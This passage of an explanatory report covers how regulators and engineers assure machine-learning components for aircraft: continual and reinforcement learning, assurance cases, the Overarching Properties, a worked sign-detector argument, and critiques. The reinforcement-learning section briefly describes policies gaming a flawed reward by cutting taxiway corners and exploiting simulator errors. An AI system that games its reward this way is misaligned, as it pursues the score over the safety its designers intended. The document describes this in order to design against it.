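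A component that keeps learning has no fixed version, and all this evidence depends on having one. If each of 200 aircraft updated its own network once a day, the fleet would produce 73,000 versions in a year. Nobody could test them all, and two aircraft of the same type might respond differently to the same runway.

The component also has to learn without reliable labels. If a camera lens slowly gets dirty, the network may adapt to the blur and then perform worse once someone cleans the lens. It may also lose some of its ability to recognise runways in snow after a summer of clear approaches, though its average performance could look excellent until the first winter storm.

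The FAA says designers could build assurance into either the operating environment, for example with runtime assurance, or the learning process. It adds that learning systems may need new regulations, including active monitoring or recurrent certification. The limits on the weight estimator's learned weights may indicate how to assure the learning process, since they guarantee something about every permitted version. But they only help prevent overflow and do not guarantee that the estimated weight is right, and nobody has a comparable limit for recognising runways.

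EASA's proposed rules exclude learning in service. The agency told Halldale that learning should happen offline and that updates should be made through controlled, documented changes. In July 2024, the FAA forecast that assurance for continually learning systems would probably remain at the "discovery" stage, the earliest in its plan, for more than three years.

### Policies learned by trial and error

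*Reinforcement learning* can produce a frozen component, although it is often confused with continual learning. A training program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score called a *reward*. It gradually adjusts a *policy*, the function that chooses an action in each situation, to increase the total reward. Developers can then freeze the policy and install it like any other network.

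Testing a policy, even a frozen one, raises problems that testing a classifier does not. A person can label an image "runway" or "no runway", but there may be no single right steering command at a given moment. Testers have to judge whole journeys because a slightly late turn may be harmless, or it may leave the aircraft unable to make the next turn.

The reward also acts as a requirement, and it can be wrong. Suppose a taxiing policy loses 1 point per second and 100 points if the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Cutting a corner saves five seconds but takes the aircraft off the taxiway once in 1,000 attempts. On average, this gains 5 points and loses 0.1, so training favours cutting the corner. The penalty would have to exceed 5,000 points to prevent this. For a failure that occurs once in a billion attempts, even a correct penalty may have no effect, because the simulator may never produce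 it during training.

A policy influences which situations the aircraft encounters, as collision avoidance advice does, whereas a runway classifier can misclassify one image without affecting the next. Developers cannot collect a complete and representative dataset beforehand, because the relevant situations depend on the finished policy. A retrained policy may lead the aircraft into situations that the old one always avoided.

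A simulator used to train a policy has to predict the consequences of actions that nobody has taken. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an air traffic control policy trained in a model of London's airspace that draws on records of more than 20 million flights. Those records show how aircraft responded to the instructions controllers gave, so when the policy chooses a different instruction, the model has to calculate what would have happened. A policy can also learn to exploit a simulator's mistakes, such as brakes that always work equally well, because doing so earns a higher reward.

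*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) finds that AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about supervised learning, does not apply directly to reinforcement learning, and proposes an iterative version. It also argues that adding safety constraints during training does not, alone, provide systematic assurance across the whole development process. The study demonstrates its method on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision. Such a vehicle can usually stop when something goes wrong, so the example leaves out one of the main difficulties of flight.

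### What Issue 3 and WG-114 offer

The proposed Issue 3 of EASA's concept paper covers both reinforcement learning and Level 3, but they are separate matters. A policy trained by reinforcement learning might only advise a pilot, which is Level 1, and a network trained by supervised learning could steer an aircraft with nobody on board.

At Level 3, the person responsible may be far away or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two substitutes for a supervising pilot. With *remote oversight*, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, so the system must detect its own problem in time. With *delegated oversight*, an independent system supervises, but it has the same difficulty as any other perception monitor.

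The essay also reports that a system with a demonstrated overall safety benefit could have its required assurance level lowered by one step, unless its failure would be catastrophic. This could help a system that prevents more accidents than it causes, but for rare accidents the applicant might need a very large amount of flying to demonstrate the benefit.

These provisions may be useful for planning research before they are useful for gaining approval. Andrew Mitchell of FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and the first at Level 3B, where nobody can override the system, in 2050.

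EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a planned report on considerations and gaps in ED-324 for reinforcement learning, due on 30 June 2027. A gap analysis can identify which of the standard's objectives fail for a learned policy, such as those that assume a labelled test set. Committees would then have to write replacements, and authorities would have to accept them, before an applicant could use them to show compliance.

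## Building and judging the safety argument

By the time a learned component is ready for approval, its maker has a hazard assessment, datasets, test results, perhaps some proofs, and a plan for monitoring the component in service. Someone then has to explain why all this shows that the aircraft is acceptably safe, and the authority has to decide whether the explanation is sound.

### What an assurance case contains

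An *assurance case* is that explanation in written form. It has four parts, which the obstacle detector can illustrate.

- A *claim* is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the detector misses at most 2% of obstacles".
- *Evidence* is the information offered in support, such as a test in which the detector found all 149 obstacles.
- The *argument* is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. Here, a detector that missed 2% or more would pass the test at most one time in twenty.
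- *Assumptions* are conditions that must hold for the reasoning to work. The test obstacles have to resemble those on real runways, for example.

If every test obstacle was a vehicle and the airline's main problem is deer, the test result is still valid, but the claim no longer follows from it. In a full safety case, each large claim rests on smaller ones, and the smallest rest directly on evidence.

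Agogino and colleagues count a document as evidence only when it comes with a checkable statement of fact. By that definition, a 300-page test report is not evidence until someone states what it confirms.

A learned component can be safe in one system and unsafe in another, as Neogi (2024) points out in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA presentation to an FAA meeting. A reviewer therefore has to check that the component meets its specification, that the assumptions about its surroundings hold, and that the two together give the aircraft the safety it needs.

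### The three Overarching Properties

An applicant still has to decide which claims to put at the top of the safety argument. One proposal is the Overarching Properties, which an international working group developed after FAA-sponsored workshops. Holloway (2019) set them out for NASA in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*.

- *Intent* means that the written record of what the system should do is correct and complete. The standard of comparison is what the people with a stake in the system need, including everything that the safety assessment and the regulations demand.
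- *Correctness* means that the finished system does what the record describes, in all foreseeable operating conditions, both normal and abnormal.
- *Innocuity* means that any part of the system that the record does not call for has no unacceptable impact. An impact is unacceptable if it undermines the safety assessment.

The 737 MAX flight control software had correctness without intent, because it followed a specification that was wrong.

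The properties do not correspond one-to-one with familiar machine learning qualities. In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway place how robust the network must be under intent, because it is a requirement, and the tests of its robustness under correctness. For generalisation, the case must also explain, under innocuity, why the system stays safe on inputs beyond the tested range.

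Applicants must state, but need not justify, the assumptions that stakeholders know enough to express what they want and that the safety assessment takes place separately. The first assumption is doubtful for a learned component, since nobody would have thought to ask that an aircraft detector ignore traffic cones.

The properties are not yet an accepted route to approval. In July 2026, Paul and colleagues wrote that the FAA and NASA were considering them as a basis for an alternative means of compliance. Until the FAA decides, an applicant who wants to use the properties has to negotiate their use for each project.

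### Arguing a case or meeting a list of objectives

Under a standard such as DO-178C, a committee has already set the objectives. The applicant discusses with the authority how to meet them, then shows that it has done so. The draft ED-324 follows the same pattern for learned components up to Level C. Under the Overarching Properties, the applicant must also propose and defend the objectives. Daw and Holloway call this a move "from box-ticking toward argued assurance".

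A list of requirements is cheaper to use and easier to apply fairly. Two companies with similar products must meet the same requirements, and a reviewer can see whether something is missing. Daw and Holloway accept that lists work well where the technology is stable and people agree on what matters. But a list rarely includes the reasons why meeting it should make anything safe. None of DO-178C's objectives directly measures how software affects the safety of an aircraft. That matters little where the method has decades of good service behind it, but that record doesn't apply to learned components.

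An argument shows the reasoning, so a reviewer can challenge it. It also takes more time to read and more skill to judge, and two reviewers may reach different verdicts. In 2017 and 2018, the working group tried to reduce this problem by writing fixed criteria for deciding whether a system has the properties. Case studies showed flaws in that approach, and the group published the properties without the criteria.

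The two methods can be combined on one aircraft. Paul and colleagues apply the properties only to the learned part and allow the existing standards for conventional software and hardware. This seems the most practical arrangement, because it limits the expensive review to the part that needs it.

### A worked argument for a sign detector

Suppose a company offers a No Entry sign detector, loosely based on the one Pai analysed, that warns the crew but cannot apply the brakes. A missing or false warning is a minor failure, so the detector needs Level D.

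The claims below are invented, but they partly follow the pattern in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), an FAA-sponsored study of a Level D battery monitor.

#### Intent

| Claim | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover every need of the crew, the airline, the safety assessment and the regulations | A review linking each need and hazard to a requirement | Reviewers can check only the needs that someone stated |
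| The limit on missed signs follows from the safety target | A calculation that assumes two signs per flight | Some airlines may pass more signs |
| The operational design domain (ODD) describes the taxiing that the aircraft will do | Airport surveys, weather records and expert review | Features that nobody listed |
| The training images suit the ODD and have correct labels | Labelling rules, a second labeller and image counts for each condition | Mistakes that both labellers make |

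The limit is 2 missed signs in 10,000. If an airline's aircraft pass ten signs per flight instead of two, the limit must fall to 4 in 100,000, and the original test results no longer support the safety case.

The 2023 study left out the claim about faulty training data because it treated training data as low-level requirements, whose quality nobody usually reviews at Level D. This reasoning is consistent, but the sign detector's safety argument should keep the claim, because testing may not reveal labelling errors that the training and test images share.

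#### Correctness

| Claim | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| The network misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 | 14,978 passes of a sign without a miss, for 95% confidence | Repeated passes of one sign in the same light are not independent |
| The test images represent real operations, and the developers never saw them | Comparison with traffic records, and a separate test team | The images may have the wrong combinations of conditions |
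| The flight computer gives the same warnings as the trained network | Runs of both on the same images, and ordinary Level D software evidence | The comparison covers only the images tried |
| The detector reports unusable images | Tests with blur, darkness and a disconnected camera | Ordinary-looking images that it gets wrong |

At two signs per flight, 14,978 passes take 7,489 flights. Twenty aircraft with recording cameras, each making four flights a day, would complete these in about three months. The company might negotiate a smaller test, since the FAA does not require a probability calculation for minor failures. The company would then have to weaken the first claim to match the smaller test.

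#### Innocuity

| Claim | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| The safety assessment covers every harmful effect of the detector's output | An analysis of missing, false, late and stuck warnings | Crews may react in ways the analysts did not expect |
| A false warning does only minor harm | Simulator trials with airline crews | Crews in a trial expect something to happen |
| False warnings are rare enough | About 750 recorded flights without one | A new cause may appear after the test |
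| No other equipment acts on the warning | Wiring and interface documents | A later modification could connect it to the brakes |

The figure of 750 flights is based on four-hour flights, with the whole limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour allotted to false warnings. That allows four false warnings in 1,000 flights, or 0.004 per flight, and three divided by 0.004 is 750. With 20 minutes of taxiing per flight, the recordings would total 250 hours, which a small company could manage.

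Neogi calls the problem in the last row "criticality creep". If someone later connects the warning to the brakes, a false warning could stop an aircraft abruptly in front of another. Most of the safety case would then need rewriting, even though the network would be unchanged.

The twelve claims are also less independent than they appear in the tables. If the ODD omits temporary signs at construction sites, the training images, test images and recorded flights may all omit them. Several claims would then fail for the same reason, even though each had its own evidence and reviewer.

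### Why innocuity is hardest

Engineers can often remove unwanted behaviour from conventional software by finding and deleting the code responsible. This is harder in a neural network because the same weights may both recognise a sign and produce false warnings.

A single invented neuron can show the difficulty. It receives two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how red an object is and one for how round it is, and the system gives a warning when the output exceeds 0.3:

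output = max(0, redness + roundness − 1.2)

| Object | Redness | Roundness | Output | Output if 1.2 becomes 1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New No Entry sign | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Faded No Entry sign | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Red logo on a catering truck | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Nobody intended the detector to warn about catering trucks. Changing 1.2 to 1.35 stops these warnings, but the detector then misses the faded sign. Different weights could separate the logo from the faded sign, but they would also change the output for other objects. The detector has no separate "catering truck" part to remove, and a real network has thousands or millions of weights that interact in this way.

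This is awkward because the wording of innocuity refers to parts that the requirements do not call for. Paul and colleagues make an argument that does not depend on identifying such parts.

1. The safety assessment identifies every behaviour of the learned component that could contribute to an unacceptable impact.
2. Requirements on the component, or on equipment that receives its output, mitigate every one of those behaviours.
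3. Therefore no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact, whether or not anyone can point to the part.

The logic is sound if the mitigations work, but the first step requires a complete list of dangers. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that such a list is complete for systems operating in the real world. In 2023 they called their argument "an ad-hoc solution".

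They expanded the second step to include downstream equipment when they moved from the battery monitor to a Level A system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A network cannot detect its own wrong answer to a normal-looking image, so something else must detect the error. However, neither monitors nor proofs ensure that the list of dangers is complete.

The sign detector largely avoids this problem because its analysts can list outputs instead of causes. Many different objects might trigger a false warning, but whatever the cause, the crew can ignore the warning or stop. A component that steers has many more ways to do harm, and the effect of each command depends on the aircraft's position and speed. Innocuity is therefore much easier to argue when a component has little authority, which is another reason to begin with such components.

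### The FAA's review of aberrant behaviour

The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. In its roadmap, the agency planned a review to collect the types of unexpected behaviour that learned components show, so that designers could allow for them. The review was due in the last quarter of 2025.

It is unclear whether any results have appeared. Two FAA-sponsored reports from mid-2026 cover related subjects. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* evaluates assurance methods. Paul and colleagues' runway study, published in July, recommends a set of AI failure modes from a 2023 paper by Blood, Herbert and Wayne as guidance. It does not cite an FAA catalogue, but this is weak evidence that none was available, because the study may have been finished well before publication.

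A catalogue would help analysts with the first step of the innocuity argument. If it listed confident answers to unfamiliar images, for example, every applicant would have to explain how its system handles them. But the catalogue would not identify which images cause the problem in a particular network, and it could cover only behaviour that somebody had already seen.

### What NASA recommends as evidence

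In a 2024 memorandum for NASA, Agogino and colleagues cover frozen neural networks trained by supervised learning. Starting from a validated statement of intent, they ask for assurance that the component contributes correctly to what the system is meant to do and does not contribute to failures of the aircraft. These two requirements overlap with correctness and innocuity.

The recommended evidence follows development from start to finish:

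- requirements for the function, its safety limits and its operating environment;
- the choice of learning algorithm and the design and complexity of the model;
- performance during development, after training and after conversion into a program that can run on the aircraft;
- the details of that conversion;
- integration into the component and then the larger system;
- checks on each of these, including how well the data cover the requirements.

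The memorandum also describes tools that can produce some of the evidence, such as FRET for writing precise requirements. It does not specify how to determine a component's criticality. It also sets no threshold for sufficient evidence, so an applicant can use it to look for gaps in a case but not to decide when the case is finished.

Neogi thinks evaluators should assess expertise alongside claims and evidence by considering the developers' qualifications, the organisation's record and how it collected its data. This background matters because a reviewer cannot repeat every test and has to rely on the applicant's account of many of them, although considering it may look unfair to newcomers.

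### What the case studies have found

Daw and Holloway list five applications of the properties to machine learning. One is to the small network that recognises devices plugged into an aircraft's electronics, where applying the properties exposed difficulties with the ODD and test coverage that other approaches had left implicit.

Another is the battery monitor, whose two networks estimate the health and charge of a battery that keeps the flight recorder running after a power failure. The data came from four lithium-ion batteries in a laboratory. The developers trained the charge network on one battery and tested it on the other three. Daw and Holloway report that the project established innocuity but could not fully show intent or correctness because of doubts about how representative the data were.

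That result is puzzling because, in the 2023 version of the argument, innocuity depends on correctness. The requirements protect the aircraft only if the component meets them, so a project that could not fully show correctness could not fully show innocuity this way. A later version may have used different reasoning, or the minor consequences of a failure may have been enough to show innocuity. Either way, a reviewer should check which claims a conclusion depends on before accepting it on its own.

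The remaining three come from *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025), which Daw and Holloway wrote with Späth, Varchev and Staudacher.

| System | What the argument relied on |
|---|---|
| Camera guidance for landing | Quality of the training data, performance measures and detection of unfamiliar images |
| Collision avoidance network that imitates a validated table | Formal verification, with safety nets in operation |
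| Engine condition monitor that combines physics with learning | Evidence about the model's behaviour and about training carried over from another task |

The three arguments shared some features but used different strategies. This supports the FAA's doubt that one guideline could suit every use of AI. It also means the next applicant cannot simply copy a published case.

Daw and Holloway conclude that real projects are using the properties "successfully". For machine learning, the success so far has been in finding gaps, and they report no approval resulting from any of the five projects. The later runway study does not present a complete safety case either. Its argument consists of general claims that engineers would still have to support with evidence, and it does not resolve how to test whether complex data are representative or how to detect a model's failures in operation.

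### What the critics say

Paul and colleagues define an argument as an attempt to convince others to believe a claim. Critics of assurance cases worry about this attempt to persuade, because the applicant writes the case, wants approval and chooses what to include. A team that sets out to show that its system is safe will tend to notice evidence that supports that conclusion.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had prepared a safety case for the fleet not long before. The official inquiry found that the safety case had missed key dangers, and that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A team whose network has performed well in thousands of tests could easily make the same assumption about its network.

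A different criticism of standards is that following a good process does not show that the product behaves safely. Neogi accepts that rigorous development will probably produce better learned components, but does not consider this correlation sufficient evidence on its own. For example, to protect against noisy images, the runway study requires the training data to include all known variations that could affect the output. A developer could fully meet that requirement and still have a network that fails on noisy images.

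The Overarching Properties do not remove this problem, because Daw and Holloway allow applicants to demonstrate a property through a structured development process without showing it directly in the finished system. An argued case can therefore rely on process as heavily as a checklist does. The advantage of an argued case is that the applicant has to explain why the process should lead to safe behaviour, and the reviewer can reject the explanation.

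*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) compares AI safety frameworks with the engineering of critical systems such as flight controls. Its criticism is broader, with three main concerns.

One problem with safety cases for AI systems is that developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. A case for the sign detector that covered only the network would leave out the crew, who are the main protection. A second problem is that developers do not explain well enough which risks they consider tolerable. This is less of a problem in aviation, because its failure classes come with limits. The third is that assurance methods lack theories for inferring how an AI system will behave. This is the most serious for aircraft, because it leaves no link between a network's training data and its behaviour. A well-organised case can make that gap easier to see, but it cannot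 fill it.

### Searching for reasons the case might be wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby still favour assurance cases, provided that developers look for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. In their method, Assurance 2.0, developers should record these doubts in the case and resolve them until no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

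For the claim that the sign detector misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, a search might go as follows.

| Defeater | How to investigate it | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The labellers overlooked the signs that the network also missed | Compare the labels with airport maps | Six more signs turn up, and the network missed two of them |
| Most of the passes were at a few airports | Count different signs as well as passes | 14,978 passes covered only 900 signs |
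| The developers adjusted the network after seeing test results | Inspect the access records | No access, so the doubt is resolved |

The first outcome defeats the claim as it stands, because the test did have misses. The second requires narrowing the claim or adding airports. Only the third does not affect the claim. The authority would see none of this if the case listed only the final, successful test.

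Daw and Holloway warn against automating cases too early. They want people to do this work by hand while a technology is new, so that applicants and authorities learn what counts as sufficient reasoning. Paul and colleagues planned in 2023 to generate parts of a case automatically from a database of requirements, arguments and evidence. Such a tool could detect a hazard that no requirement addresses, but it would be much less likely to detect a foolish requirement.

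Listing defeaters does not fully address the worry that a safety case can persuade without being sound. Its authors can fill it with weak doubts that are easy to dismiss, and they cannot list doubts that never occurred to them. An independent team should therefore do some of the search for defeaters, preferably with access to the network. The case should also record which doubts its authors rejected and why, so that the authority can disagree.

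### Questions for the reviewer

A reviewer of a learned component should put at least these questions to the applicant.

1. Why does this function need a learned component? Neogi advises using AI only when necessary, and a simpler design may need a much shorter argument.
2. Where does the system end? The answer should account for the camera, the preparation of images, the crew and any equipment that acts on the output.
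3. Who decided what the system should do, and whom did they not ask?
4. Which assumption would do the most damage if it were wrong? Someone should be responsible for checking it in service.
5. Why is this much evidence enough for this assurance level?
6. Do the results belong to the version that will fly, on the computer that will run it?
7. Who had access to the test data, and how many versions did the team test on them?
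8. What has the network done that nobody wanted? If the answer is "nothing", the reviewer should ask how the team looked.
9. What will the aircraft do when the network gives a wrong answer that looks normal?
10. Which claims would fail together if the ODD left something out?
11. After an accident, could investigators reconstruct what the network received and what it did?
12. Who tried to prove the case wrong, and what did they find?
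13. What test result would have led the applicant to withdraw the claim?
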